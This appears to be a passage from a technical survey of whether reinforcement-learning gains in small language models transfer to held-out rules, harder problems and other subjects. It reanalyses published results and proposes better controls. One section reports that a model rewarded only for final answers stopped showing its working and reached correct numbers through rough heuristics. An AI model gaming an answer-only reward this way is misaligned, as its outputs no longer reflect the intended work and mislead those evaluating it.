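But this kind of transfer is limited by what the starting model can already do. The models that mastered one type of logic puzzle did no better on the others. If the gain consists of putting answers in a box, it will carry over to any test that asks for a box and disappear in settings that don't. The starting model's pass@k on the new task is more useful for predicting where an elicited gain will appear than its improvement on the old task.

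In the comparison between the two splits, a near-zero OPG on MATH is therefore weak evidence about the role of the training problems when the starting model is a Qwen model. It would be more informative alongside two simple controls, a run on a single problem and a run with a format reward, each with the same number of updates as the full run. Any further gain from the full run might depend on the problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on the wind problem with the dataset's answer beat the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH-500, out of a total gain of 36.8, and by 5.8 points on average over six benchmarks.

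A better comparison would use a task where the shortcuts fail, such as SynLogic. If a model trained on some puzzles rose from 2% to 40% on new ones, and a model trained on the test puzzles did no better, elicitation from a few examples could not explain the match. The first model would have learned something from its training puzzles that it could use on others.

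## Testing on distant subjects and altered problems

If RL taught a model something about reasoning, part of the gain should remain when the problems change subject or wording. To check this, an experimenter scores both the RL-trained model and its starting model on the original problems and on the changed ones, then compares the two gains:

gain lost = (RL-trained − starting accuracy on the original problems) − (RL-trained − starting accuracy on the changed problems)

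Measuring how much of an RL gain carries over to changed problems requires testing the starting model on them too, because the changed problems may simply be harder. If the RL-trained model falls from 75% to 45% and the starting model falls from 69% to 39%, RL added six points on both sets and none of the gain was lost.

### Distance from the training problems

Chen and colleagues tested whether gains shrink as problems become less like the training problems. They used an embedding model to group 44,785 problems by meaning into three clusters, and took the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster as a narrow training set. They then ranked the rest by distance from the centre of that set, cut the ranking into five equal bins and drew 80 test problems from each.

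The table shows how many points each model gained over its starting model after RL on the 2,000 problems.

| Model | Nearest bin | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |
| First version of the paper (size not given) | +17.50 | +0.75 | 0.00 | −1.25 | −2.50 |

They call the negative values a "performance inversion" and conclude that narrow training can actively harm performance. But with 80 problems, one model's accuracy has a standard error of about 5.6 points when it is near 50%, and a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. Comparing the models problem by problem is more precise, but even if only ten of the 80 results changed, four for the better and six for the worse, the standard error of the difference would be 3.9 points, which is still larger than the loss.

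The evidence for a downward trend is stronger than the evidence for harm. Five unrelated numbers would be in strictly falling order only 1 time in 120, and both models show that order. However, the models were presumably tested on the same problems, so the two results may not be independent.

The scores in the first version suggest another explanation for the trend. The RL-trained model scored between 43% and 47% in every bin. The starting model scored 42.5% to 47.5% in four of them but only 28.75% in the nearest. So RL mostly brought the model up to its usual level on one group of problems where it had done unusually badly, perhaps because of the answer format they required. The final version gives only the gains, so a reader can't check whether the same thing happened again.

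The two versions also define distance differently. In the first, Chen and colleagues measured it on a two-dimensional map of the problems, which distorts long distances. In the final version, they measured it between the problems' full embeddings, so the training set and all five bins changed.

Even the farthest bin may not be very far away, because the paper's appendix describes all 44,785 problems as mathematics. The test therefore probably measures transfer from one kind of mathematics problem to another.

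### Problems with an altered rule

Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems to test whether models reason from what a problem states or recite what they already know. For each problem, Gemini replaced a rule that the solution depends on with an invented one, stated the new rule in the problem and wrote a new solution. A response counts as correct only if it applies the invented rule.

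The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on standard problems and 41.2% on altered ones. The 3B model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both altered scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that the altered set has about 500 problems. The standard error would then be about 2 points, so chance can't explain drops of this size.

One published example changes the order of operations to "PESAMD" (parentheses, exponents, subtraction and addition, then multiplication and division). The task is to evaluate *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2), and the working uses *x* = 0.

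- Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is 0 − 2 = −2, so the answer is 3.
- Under the usual rule, the numerator is 3 × 0 − 2 = −2 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 1. This is the answer the model gave.

The expected answer depends on treating 3*x* as an ordinary multiplication that has to wait its turn. But many people read 3*x* as a single quantity, and the new rule doesn't mention multiplication without a sign. On that reading, the numerator is 0 − 2 = −2 and the answer is 1 under the new rule too. A model could follow the rule and still be marked wrong. (The working shown for this model does multiply first, but the final answer alone can't reveal why.)

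The first version of the paper had the same working but gave the two answers as 9 and 14/3. Those are the answers to a longer problem, the sum *f*(−2) + *f*(−1) + *f*(0). Under the new rule each term is 3, so the sum is 9. Under the usual rule the terms are 2, 5/3 and 1, so the sum is 14/3. Someone probably shortened the example and forgot to change the answers.

Another example redefines average speed as time divided by distance. For a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours, the reference answer is 1/60 km/h, but the new formula gives hours per kilometre. A third example is clear. The usual rule for counting the divisors of 12 multiplies (2 + 1) by (1 + 1) to get 6, and the altered rule adds them to get 5.

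Three PhD students audited 50 altered problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable. Faults at that rate would explain only a small part of a 34-point drop. However, neither criterion covered whether Gemini's reference answers were correct, and wrong reference answers would lower every model's score.

The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues give no score for the starting models on the altered problems. Their standard scores match the MATH test scores in the first version exactly, and there the 7B starting model scored 68.8%, so RL had added 6 points. What the 41.2% means depends on the missing number:

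| If the 7B starting model scored this on altered problems | RL's effect there | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2% | +6.0 | The whole gain carried over |
| 41.2% | 0.0 | The gain did not carry over, but RL did no harm |
| 50.0% | −8.8 | RL made the model worse at following new rules |

All three are plausible. Pretraining gives a model far more practice with the usual order of operations than a short RL run does, so the habit of ignoring a new rule could easily have formed before the RL run.

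### Changed numbers and changed structure

A perturbed benchmark makes smaller changes, and its answers are easier to check. In one MATH-500 problem, which Qwen2.5-7B completed from its opening words, the task is to count the integers *n* > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because 24 has eight divisors and 1 is excluded.

Changing only the number, to 2³⁶, makes the answer 8. A model that has memorised the original answer will still give 7, while one that can apply the method will get 8. Changing the structure, to 2²⁴ × 3¹⁶, makes the answer 3, because *n* must now divide both 24 and 16. A model that has learned to count the divisors of the first exponent will still give 7. Together, the two changes help distinguish memorising an answer, applying a method by habit and adapting the method to a new problem.

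A drop in score from the original problems to the perturbed versions does not show the effect of RL unless the starting model is also tested on both. If the starting model memorised the originals, its score will drop too. If RL produces a large gain on the originals but a small one on versions with new numbers, that would mean it had mainly made recall more reliable. If the gain remains when the numbers change but not when the structure does, RL has probably strengthened fixed procedures.

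### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models, before and after training, on subjects well outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy using GRPO with rewards for correct answers, and another using SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning.

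| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
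| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

After RL on mathematics alone, the model improved on every other benchmark. The 11-point gain in programming is the strongest evidence of generalisation, because SFT on the same problems lowered that score, so not just any extra training would have raised it. The 55-point gain in planning is much weaker evidence, because SFT produced an even larger gain and the starting score of 10.7% suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer before training.

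Huan and colleagues measure transfer with a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks by the average relative gain on mathematics benchmarks. A relative gain is the gain divided by the starting score, so a benchmark with a low starting score can dominate the index. Recalculating from the published scores gives the RL-trained model an index of about 84% for other reasoning tasks (the paper gives 79.6%), but 15% when ACPBench is excluded.

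The gains in points are a better guide than the index. Because the index divides by the mathematics gain, it is also inflated for models that learned little mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on solutions written without the thinking mode, gained only 3 points on AIME 2024 and got worse at programming and HeadQA, yet its index is 741.5%.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 published RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 in other subjects. A few extreme cases skew these averages, including three models that lost more than 23 points outside their subjects, but the medians (+1.7 and −2.5) show the same pattern.

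Because those models came from different laboratories with different recipes, Hu and colleagues also ran RL themselves, for one epoch on 40,000 mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Algorithm | Gain in mathematics | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 |

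The Llama model improved outside mathematics, and the improvement is statistically significant by the researchers' own test, so there was some transfer to new subjects, even though the gain was smaller. The researchers nevertheless emphasise that the gap between the two columns is about five points in every row, and take this as evidence that poor transfer is inherent to RL.

"Elsewhere" also combines programming with law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. In the R1-Distill run with GRPO, mathematics training helped with programming and hurt on the knowledge-heavy subjects. It makes sense that it doesn't teach a model case law, since rewards for mathematics answers contain no legal facts. But some of the knowledge scores are doubtful. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.26% before another group trained it on finance and 1.28% after. Guessing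 would score far higher, so the checker evidently failed to parse most of the answers.

The choice of starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, and elicitation can greatly improve such a model's results on any subject. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such models. If so, the broad gains Huan and colleagues found came partly from elicitation, and the narrow gains Hu and colleagues found are closer to what models learned from training on mathematics.

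### Whether SFT transfers less than RL

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that they used synthetic tasks and did not train the SFT models on long worked reasoning. It also notes that Huan and colleagues, who reported a similar pattern in mathematics, trained for relatively few epochs. It argues that many of these comparisons measure whether a model retains its existing abilities after training, while the claim is about acquiring new ones.

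That distinction fits the table above. On IFEval, RL raised the score by less than a point while SFT lowered it by 27, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the harm SFT did. RL also changed the model less. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's word choices with the starting model's on a request to write a resignation email. The RL-trained model's choices had shifted at 14 tokens and the SFT model's at 158, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong to solving problems.

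Better training data can remove much of SFT's disadvantage. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that a model trained on fixed prompts learns to ignore the instructions, and so fails when they change. When the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on their benchmarks.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the amount and source of the training data. RL learns from eight attempts at each problem, while SFT usually learns from one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and trained SFT versions on different sets of solutions to the same problems. They averaged the scores over 12 benchmarks outside mathematics.

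| Training | Number of solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a 90:10 mixture of the two | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

The larger sets match the number of attempts that RL used, and about 98,000 of their solutions have wrong final answers. With this much data, SFT transferred as well as RL. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, and each model had only one training run. The result was similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL averaged 42.5 and the best SFT mixture 42.6.

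For Qwen2.5-7B, however, SFT caught up only when most of its training solutions came from the model that had already been through RL. With solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, it remained seven points behind, even at the larger size. So a model can acquire whatever transfers through imitation, without an RL update of its own, but in this experiment most of the solutions it needed to imitate still came from a model trained with RL.

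It is less certain how much of the ten-point gain is reasoning. MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and ACPBench account for four fifths of RL's total gain over the 12 benchmarks, and the average gain on the other nine was 2.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the starting model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing, and RL raised this to 45.7%. One of the SFT models scored 1.1%, so it must rarely have given an answer that the checker could read.

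Scores on three of those nine, HEAD-QA, ARC (school science) and PIQA (physical common sense), changed by a point or less. The evaluation package that Hou and colleagues used normally scores these by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. The model writes nothing, so it can't lose marks for format, but it also can't reason before answering. The nearly unchanged scores therefore suggest that mathematics training added no knowledge of these subjects, but they don't show whether it improved the model's reasoning about them.

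### Tracing a failure to RL

Before attributing a failure on changed problems to RL, an experimenter has to rule out that the changes made the problems harder for any model. This requires at least four scores, obtained by testing both the starting model and the RL-trained model on the original and changed problems, with the same prompts and answer checker.

Rewriting a problem also changes its length and style. For the altered-rule test, a good control would rewrite each problem in the same way but keep the usual rule. If accuracy falls on these versions too, the wording is causing the drop. Someone should also check the answer key by independently solving a sample of the altered problems.

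The distance test needs a second training set. The experimenter would train one model on 2,000 problems from the near end of the ranking and another on 2,000 from the far end, then score both on unused problems from all five bins. If each model gains most on problems close to the ones it trained on, distance matters. If both gain least in the same bin, the problems in that bin are hard to improve on.

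If RL changes the result on a fifth of the problems and the model answers each problem once, each bin would need about 1,250 problems to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the gains in two bins. Chen and colleagues used 80 problems per bin, although more than 8,500 were available in each.

To test transfer between subjects, it would help to add a model trained on the same mathematics problems but rewarded only for the format of its answers. Any gains by this model in planning or medicine come from learning how to answer. If the model rewarded for correct answers gains clearly more over several training runs, the additional gain depends on the reward for getting the mathematics right.

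## Testing on held-out rules and harder tasks

Results on the altered MATH problems were hard to interpret partly because a language model had written both the problems and the answer key. A program that generates tasks can compute each answer exactly and produce as many problems as the experimenter wants. It also lets the experimenter keep a chosen rule or skill out of training.

### How to hold out a rule

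The experimenter writes a set of rules, such as 24 functions that change one string of digits into another, and a generator that turns each rule into thousands of problems. As in a split by template, some rules appear only in the test set, so the model never trains on them. The experimenter can also hold out problem sizes, combinations of skills or solution methods. RandomCalculation's arithmetic problems were new in a weaker sense, because its training and validation problems followed the same rules.

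Testing in stages helps, starting with new problems of the trained kind, then held-out rules and larger or differently structured problems. If the model fails at the first stage, its later failures are not evidence about generalisation. The model from before reinforcement learning needs the same tests, as it did with altered problems.

### Running a function backwards

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign and comparing the last digit with the first. The inputs 20, 31 and 42 all produce the output 22.

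Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 18 functions, and six others were held out. The training problems had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. Training ran for 200 updates of 16 problems each, so at most 3,200 of the 50,000 training problems affected the model.

The model scored about 90% on the held-out functions with outputs of the same length. It still scored above 80% when the problems required three to six inputs, but it scored 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

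A sample problem shows what went wrong. The function shortens its input by one digit. It adds the first and last digits, puts the middle digits after that sum, and replaces each of these values with its remainder after division by 5. The task is to find three inputs that give 424331344.

- **Derivation** works backwards from the code. The middle digits can simply be 24331344, and the first and last digits must add up to 4 (or 9, or 14). This gives 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442.
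- **Enumeration** guesses all ten digits at once and checks the result. Only about one guess in two million would be right.

Pang and Wang had Gemini label whether each response used derivation, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 responses. The model used derivation 85% of the time on held-out functions of the familiar kind, but 48% of the time on the length-changing functions. Most of the failures there were loops of guesses that ran until the model reached its token limit. So the model had learned a good method but often didn't use it when the problems looked different.

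The failure appeared only when the form of the problem changed as well as the functions. Pang and Wang had deliberately built the six held-out functions from the same elements as the training functions, such as comparisons of neighbouring digits and running totals.

### Why one-answer tasks helped

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original tasks and tasks with exactly one right answer. A typical one-answer function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. Adding these tasks helped considerably, even though they are less like the test, which requires several answers, than the original tasks are. The table shows the results on length-changing functions, averaged over three training runs.

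| Training | Accuracy | Share of responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer tasks only | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Equal mixture with one-answer tasks | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Both models scored about 91% to 92% on the familiar kind of problem.

Their explanation concerns how RL divides credit among the steps of a response. Let *p* be the chance that the model will reach a right answer from what it has written so far. Each new token changes *p* by some amount Δ*p*. By the end, *p* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so over a response of *T* tokens the changes add up to

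reward − starting success rate = Δ*p*₁ + Δ*p*₂ + … + Δ*p*_T.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. But Pang and Wang show that with large groups, the average update is the same as if each token had received its own Δ*p*, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the problem's success rate. On average, GRPO therefore reinforces tokens that make success more likely, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

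Derivation should have the largest advantage over guessing when right answers are rare, because one step of a derivation can rule out most of the candidates, whereas a wrong guess rules out only one. For the output 22, 16 of the 100 possible inputs are right, so finding one takes log₂(100/16), or about 2.6 bits of information. If only one input were right, it would take about 6.6 bits.

Two other changes that made guessing less effective also increased derivation. One cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and the other banned certain digits at certain positions. Adding more multi-answer functions did not help, so variety alone doesn't explain the effect.

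More frequent use of derivation accounts for only part of the improvement. In the main run, the model trained on multi-answer tasks scored 6.0% and used derivation 48% of the time, so its derivations averaged at most 12.5%. The mixed model scored 25.2% and used derivation 91.6% of the time, so its derivations averaged at least 18%, even if all its guesses were right. The one-answer tasks must therefore have made the derivations more reliable, perhaps through practice with remainders, which all six length-changing functions require.

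With three one-answer tasks for every multi-answer task, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate than with the equal mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers.

Pang and Wang also tested both models on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose from 35.1% before RL to 35.9% for the first model and 39.8% for the mixed one. This is weak evidence of transfer to mathematics, because nearly 90% of the mixed model's gain comes from the three smallest benchmarks, where it solved nine more problems in total.

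The results also depend on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar kind of problem after RL, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 updates. Pang and Wang chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it lay between these two, so the same switch might not appear in other models.

### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues, applies the same approach to mathematics. The researchers wrote 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator has a measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it under three kinds of shift.

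**Harder instances.** The exploratory test trains the model on complexity levels 1 and 2, then gives it higher levels of the same problem. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a summary published by the research institute Ai2, reports average gains of 38 points at the trained levels and 19 points on moderately harder problems. Results were best on logic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% above them. But on finding greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% whether training covered levels 1 to 2 or 1 to 4.

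The compositional test trains a model on two skills separately, then tests it on problems that require both. RL raised accuracy on a polygon-rotation task from 13% to 69%, but typically raised accuracy on the combined problems by less than 6 percentage points.

This result is weaker evidence against generalisation than it appears, because the model had not always learned both skills. One combined problem asks for the number of rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a 12-sided polygon. It is meant to combine the rotation skill with counting patterns in strings of letters, but accuracy on pattern counting rose only from 6% to 16%. If solving the combined problem required independent success at both skills, even a model that combined them perfectly would be expected to score only 11% (0.69 for rotation × 0.16 for pattern counting). Learning to count letter patterns also seems unlikely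 to teach a model to count rectangles.

**New strategies.** In the transformative test, the familiar method stops working. During training, the model learns to solve polynomial equations by trying fractions built from the divisors of the coefficients. A test problem is

*x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0,

which has no rational solution, so trying fractions finds nothing. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. One solution is *t*⁵ = 8, which gives *x* = 2^0.6 − 2^0.4, or about 0.196.

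Scores on these problems usually stayed close to zero after RL. In one of the seven settings they rose by 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the responses and found that the model was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on some easy variants. On matrix rank, RL raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points, but accuracy on the problems designed for another method fell from 70% to about 40%, apparently because RL had made the model less likely to use other methods.

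### Composing functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about combined skills. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function might remove repeated neighbouring letters, changing "tiheass" to "tiheas", and another might then reverse the result to give "saehit".

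The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately by training it on its own correct solutions. The model wrote these solutions with the function's code in its prompt, but the researchers removed the code before training, so the model had to remember what each function name meant. They then ran RL on some of the functions and tested the model on combinations of the others. The model was therefore familiar with each held-out function, but had never combined them during RL.

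The outcome depended on whether the RL problems involved any combining:

| Training after the first stage | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | – | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions for pairs | – | 15% | under 3% | – |

After RL on pairs of functions, the model could solve some problems that nested three or four functions, which it had never practised. Before this RL, it had scored about 5% on three-function problems and about 1% on four-function problems, and it had ignored the nesting entirely in more than half of its responses to the three-function ones. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting on those problems, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

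The skill carries over only partly to problems that nest more functions. If errors are independent, a score of 64% on pairs corresponds to about 80% per function, which predicts 51% with three functions and 41% with four. The model scored well below both figures. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to track the nesting.

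Yuan and colleagues also tested transfer to Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 − 14 + 18. A model that had learned the two-number version solved 17% of three-number problems. After RL on single string functions it solved 20%, and after RL that included pairs it solved 35%, although this RL contained no Countdown problems. A model that had not first learned the two-number version failed completely. This is good evidence that RL taught something general about combining steps, though it helped only when the model already knew the steps.

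On problems with five nested functions, the RL-trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This contrasts with the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, who found that such leads shrink as the number of attempts increases.

### Right answers without the intended steps

A model can also do well on larger problems without using the method the experimenter intended. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two problems with known solution methods. They tested it on list lengths not used in training and scored both its numerical answer and the exact list of items behind that answer.

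In activity scheduling, the task is to choose as many activities as possible without overlaps. The standard method sorts them by finishing time and repeatedly takes the next one that fits. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the task is to pick as many numbers as possible from a list, keeping their order, so that each is larger than the one before. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the best choice is 335, 452 and 606, so the answer is their count, 3.

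RL that rewarded only the numerical answer improved both the answers and the schedules on scheduling problems. The most common answer among 256 attempts was right on about 68% of problems, up from 24%, and the most common schedule was right on 34%, up from 0.4%. On subsequence problems, RL also improved the numerical answers, but the model soon stopped showing any working and its lists did not improve. The length of the best subsequence is a small whole number, so a rough estimate is often exactly right. A benchmark that checked only numerical answers would have shown progress on both kinds of problem.

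When the reward required the exact list, the most common list was right on 42% of subsequence problems, up from about 8%. Accuracy on the numerical answer rose much less, from 58% to 63%. RL could therefore improve the lists, which had been poor largely because the reward did not require them to be exact.

Alam and Rastogi present two further pieces of evidence for shortcuts, both weaker than they seem. On scheduling, models trained with list rewards often began with a "sorted" list of activities. Only about 2% of these lists were completely correct, yet the schedule the models gave most often for a problem was right about 72% of the time, so the written list evidently didn't determine the schedule. But the same schedule can be found without a full sort, by repeatedly taking the earliest-finishing activity that still fits.

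On the subsequence task, they used simple features of the number list to predict the model's answers. The features explained 74% of the variation in answers after RL with the answer-only reward, and none of it before. They take this as a sign that RL strengthened simple heuristics. But the features include several approximations to the correct answer, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem properly. The mismatch between the numbers and the lists is better evidence that RL strengthened heuristics.

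### Why the results differ

*OMEGA* and the string-composition study trained their models differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether RL teaches models to combine skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues rewarded each skill separately, and their model failed at combinations. Yuan and colleagues' model also failed when they trained it this way. It succeeded only after RL on pairs of skills, and they suggest that the lack of such training explains *OMEGA*'s result.

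He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a controlled comparison, reported in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models on either single operations, such as inserting one item into a list, or sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences, while training on sequences usually improved performance on both. On a task that splits into branches and later merges their results, models trained on single operations performed those operations almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to near zero on larger versions of the whole task.

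Success also depends on what the model can do before RL. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught copies of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles in an invented notation. Some copies learned to work forwards from the start, some backwards from the result, and some both ways. RL on longer puzzles left the forwards-only models at about 60% and the backwards-only models at about 50%. Models that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because RL taught them which method suited which puzzle, and no new method appeared during RL. This fits the failure on new strategies in *OMEGA*, where the ordinary training problems gave the model no reason to try the method that the test required.

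It is also not always clear whether a harder test requires a new skill or just more steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. In the string experiments, going from one function to two requires the model to use one function's result as the input to another, while going from two to four mostly requires repeating that step.

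Researchers still disagree about whether RL itself creates the ability to combine skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report that a few well-chosen SFT examples can teach it, and that RL preserves the ability without extending it to deeper combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite for a small artificial language, where the RL-trained model solved held-out problems that the starting model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

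Nearly all these results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier systems may not fail in the same way, and the best of them now score highly on ARC-AGI-3, where they have to discover the rules themselves.

### What a random split would have hidden

If the experimenters had split their RL problems at random, the test problems would have been of the same kind as the training problems. The third column below shows the closest available estimate of the results on such a test.

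| Study | RL training | Problems of the trained kind | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Wang | Multi-answer functions | about 90% | 6% on length-changing functions |
| Sun and colleagues | Matrix rank | gain of 56 points | loss of about 30 points when another method was needed |
| Sun and colleagues | Polygon rotation | gain of 56 points | typically under 6 points on combined skills |
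| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | about 90% | near 0% on three nested functions |

For Pang and Wang, the 90% comes from held-out functions, so a random split would probably have given a score at least as high.

Adding the harder problems to the pool before splitting it would not have solved this, because some of them would have entered the training set. In the string-composition study, for example, a random split of problems with one and two functions would have trained the model on pairs. The model would probably have done well on the test pairs, and the test would not have shown that practice on single functions was not enough.

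OPG would not have revealed these failures either. Pang and Wang's two models both scored 91% to 92% on the familiar kind of problem. If a model trained directly on those test problems had scored 93%, OPG would have been between 1% and 2% for both models, even though one was about four times as accurate as the other on length-changing functions.

Training a model on the test split is more informative when the split is by rule. An experimenter could train a third model on the length-changing functions and score it on those same problems. If it reached 90%, the 6% and 25% scores would mostly reflect a failure to generalise. If it reached only 30%, the tasks would be hard for a model of this size even with direct practice, and the mixed model would already have most of the ability this training could give it.
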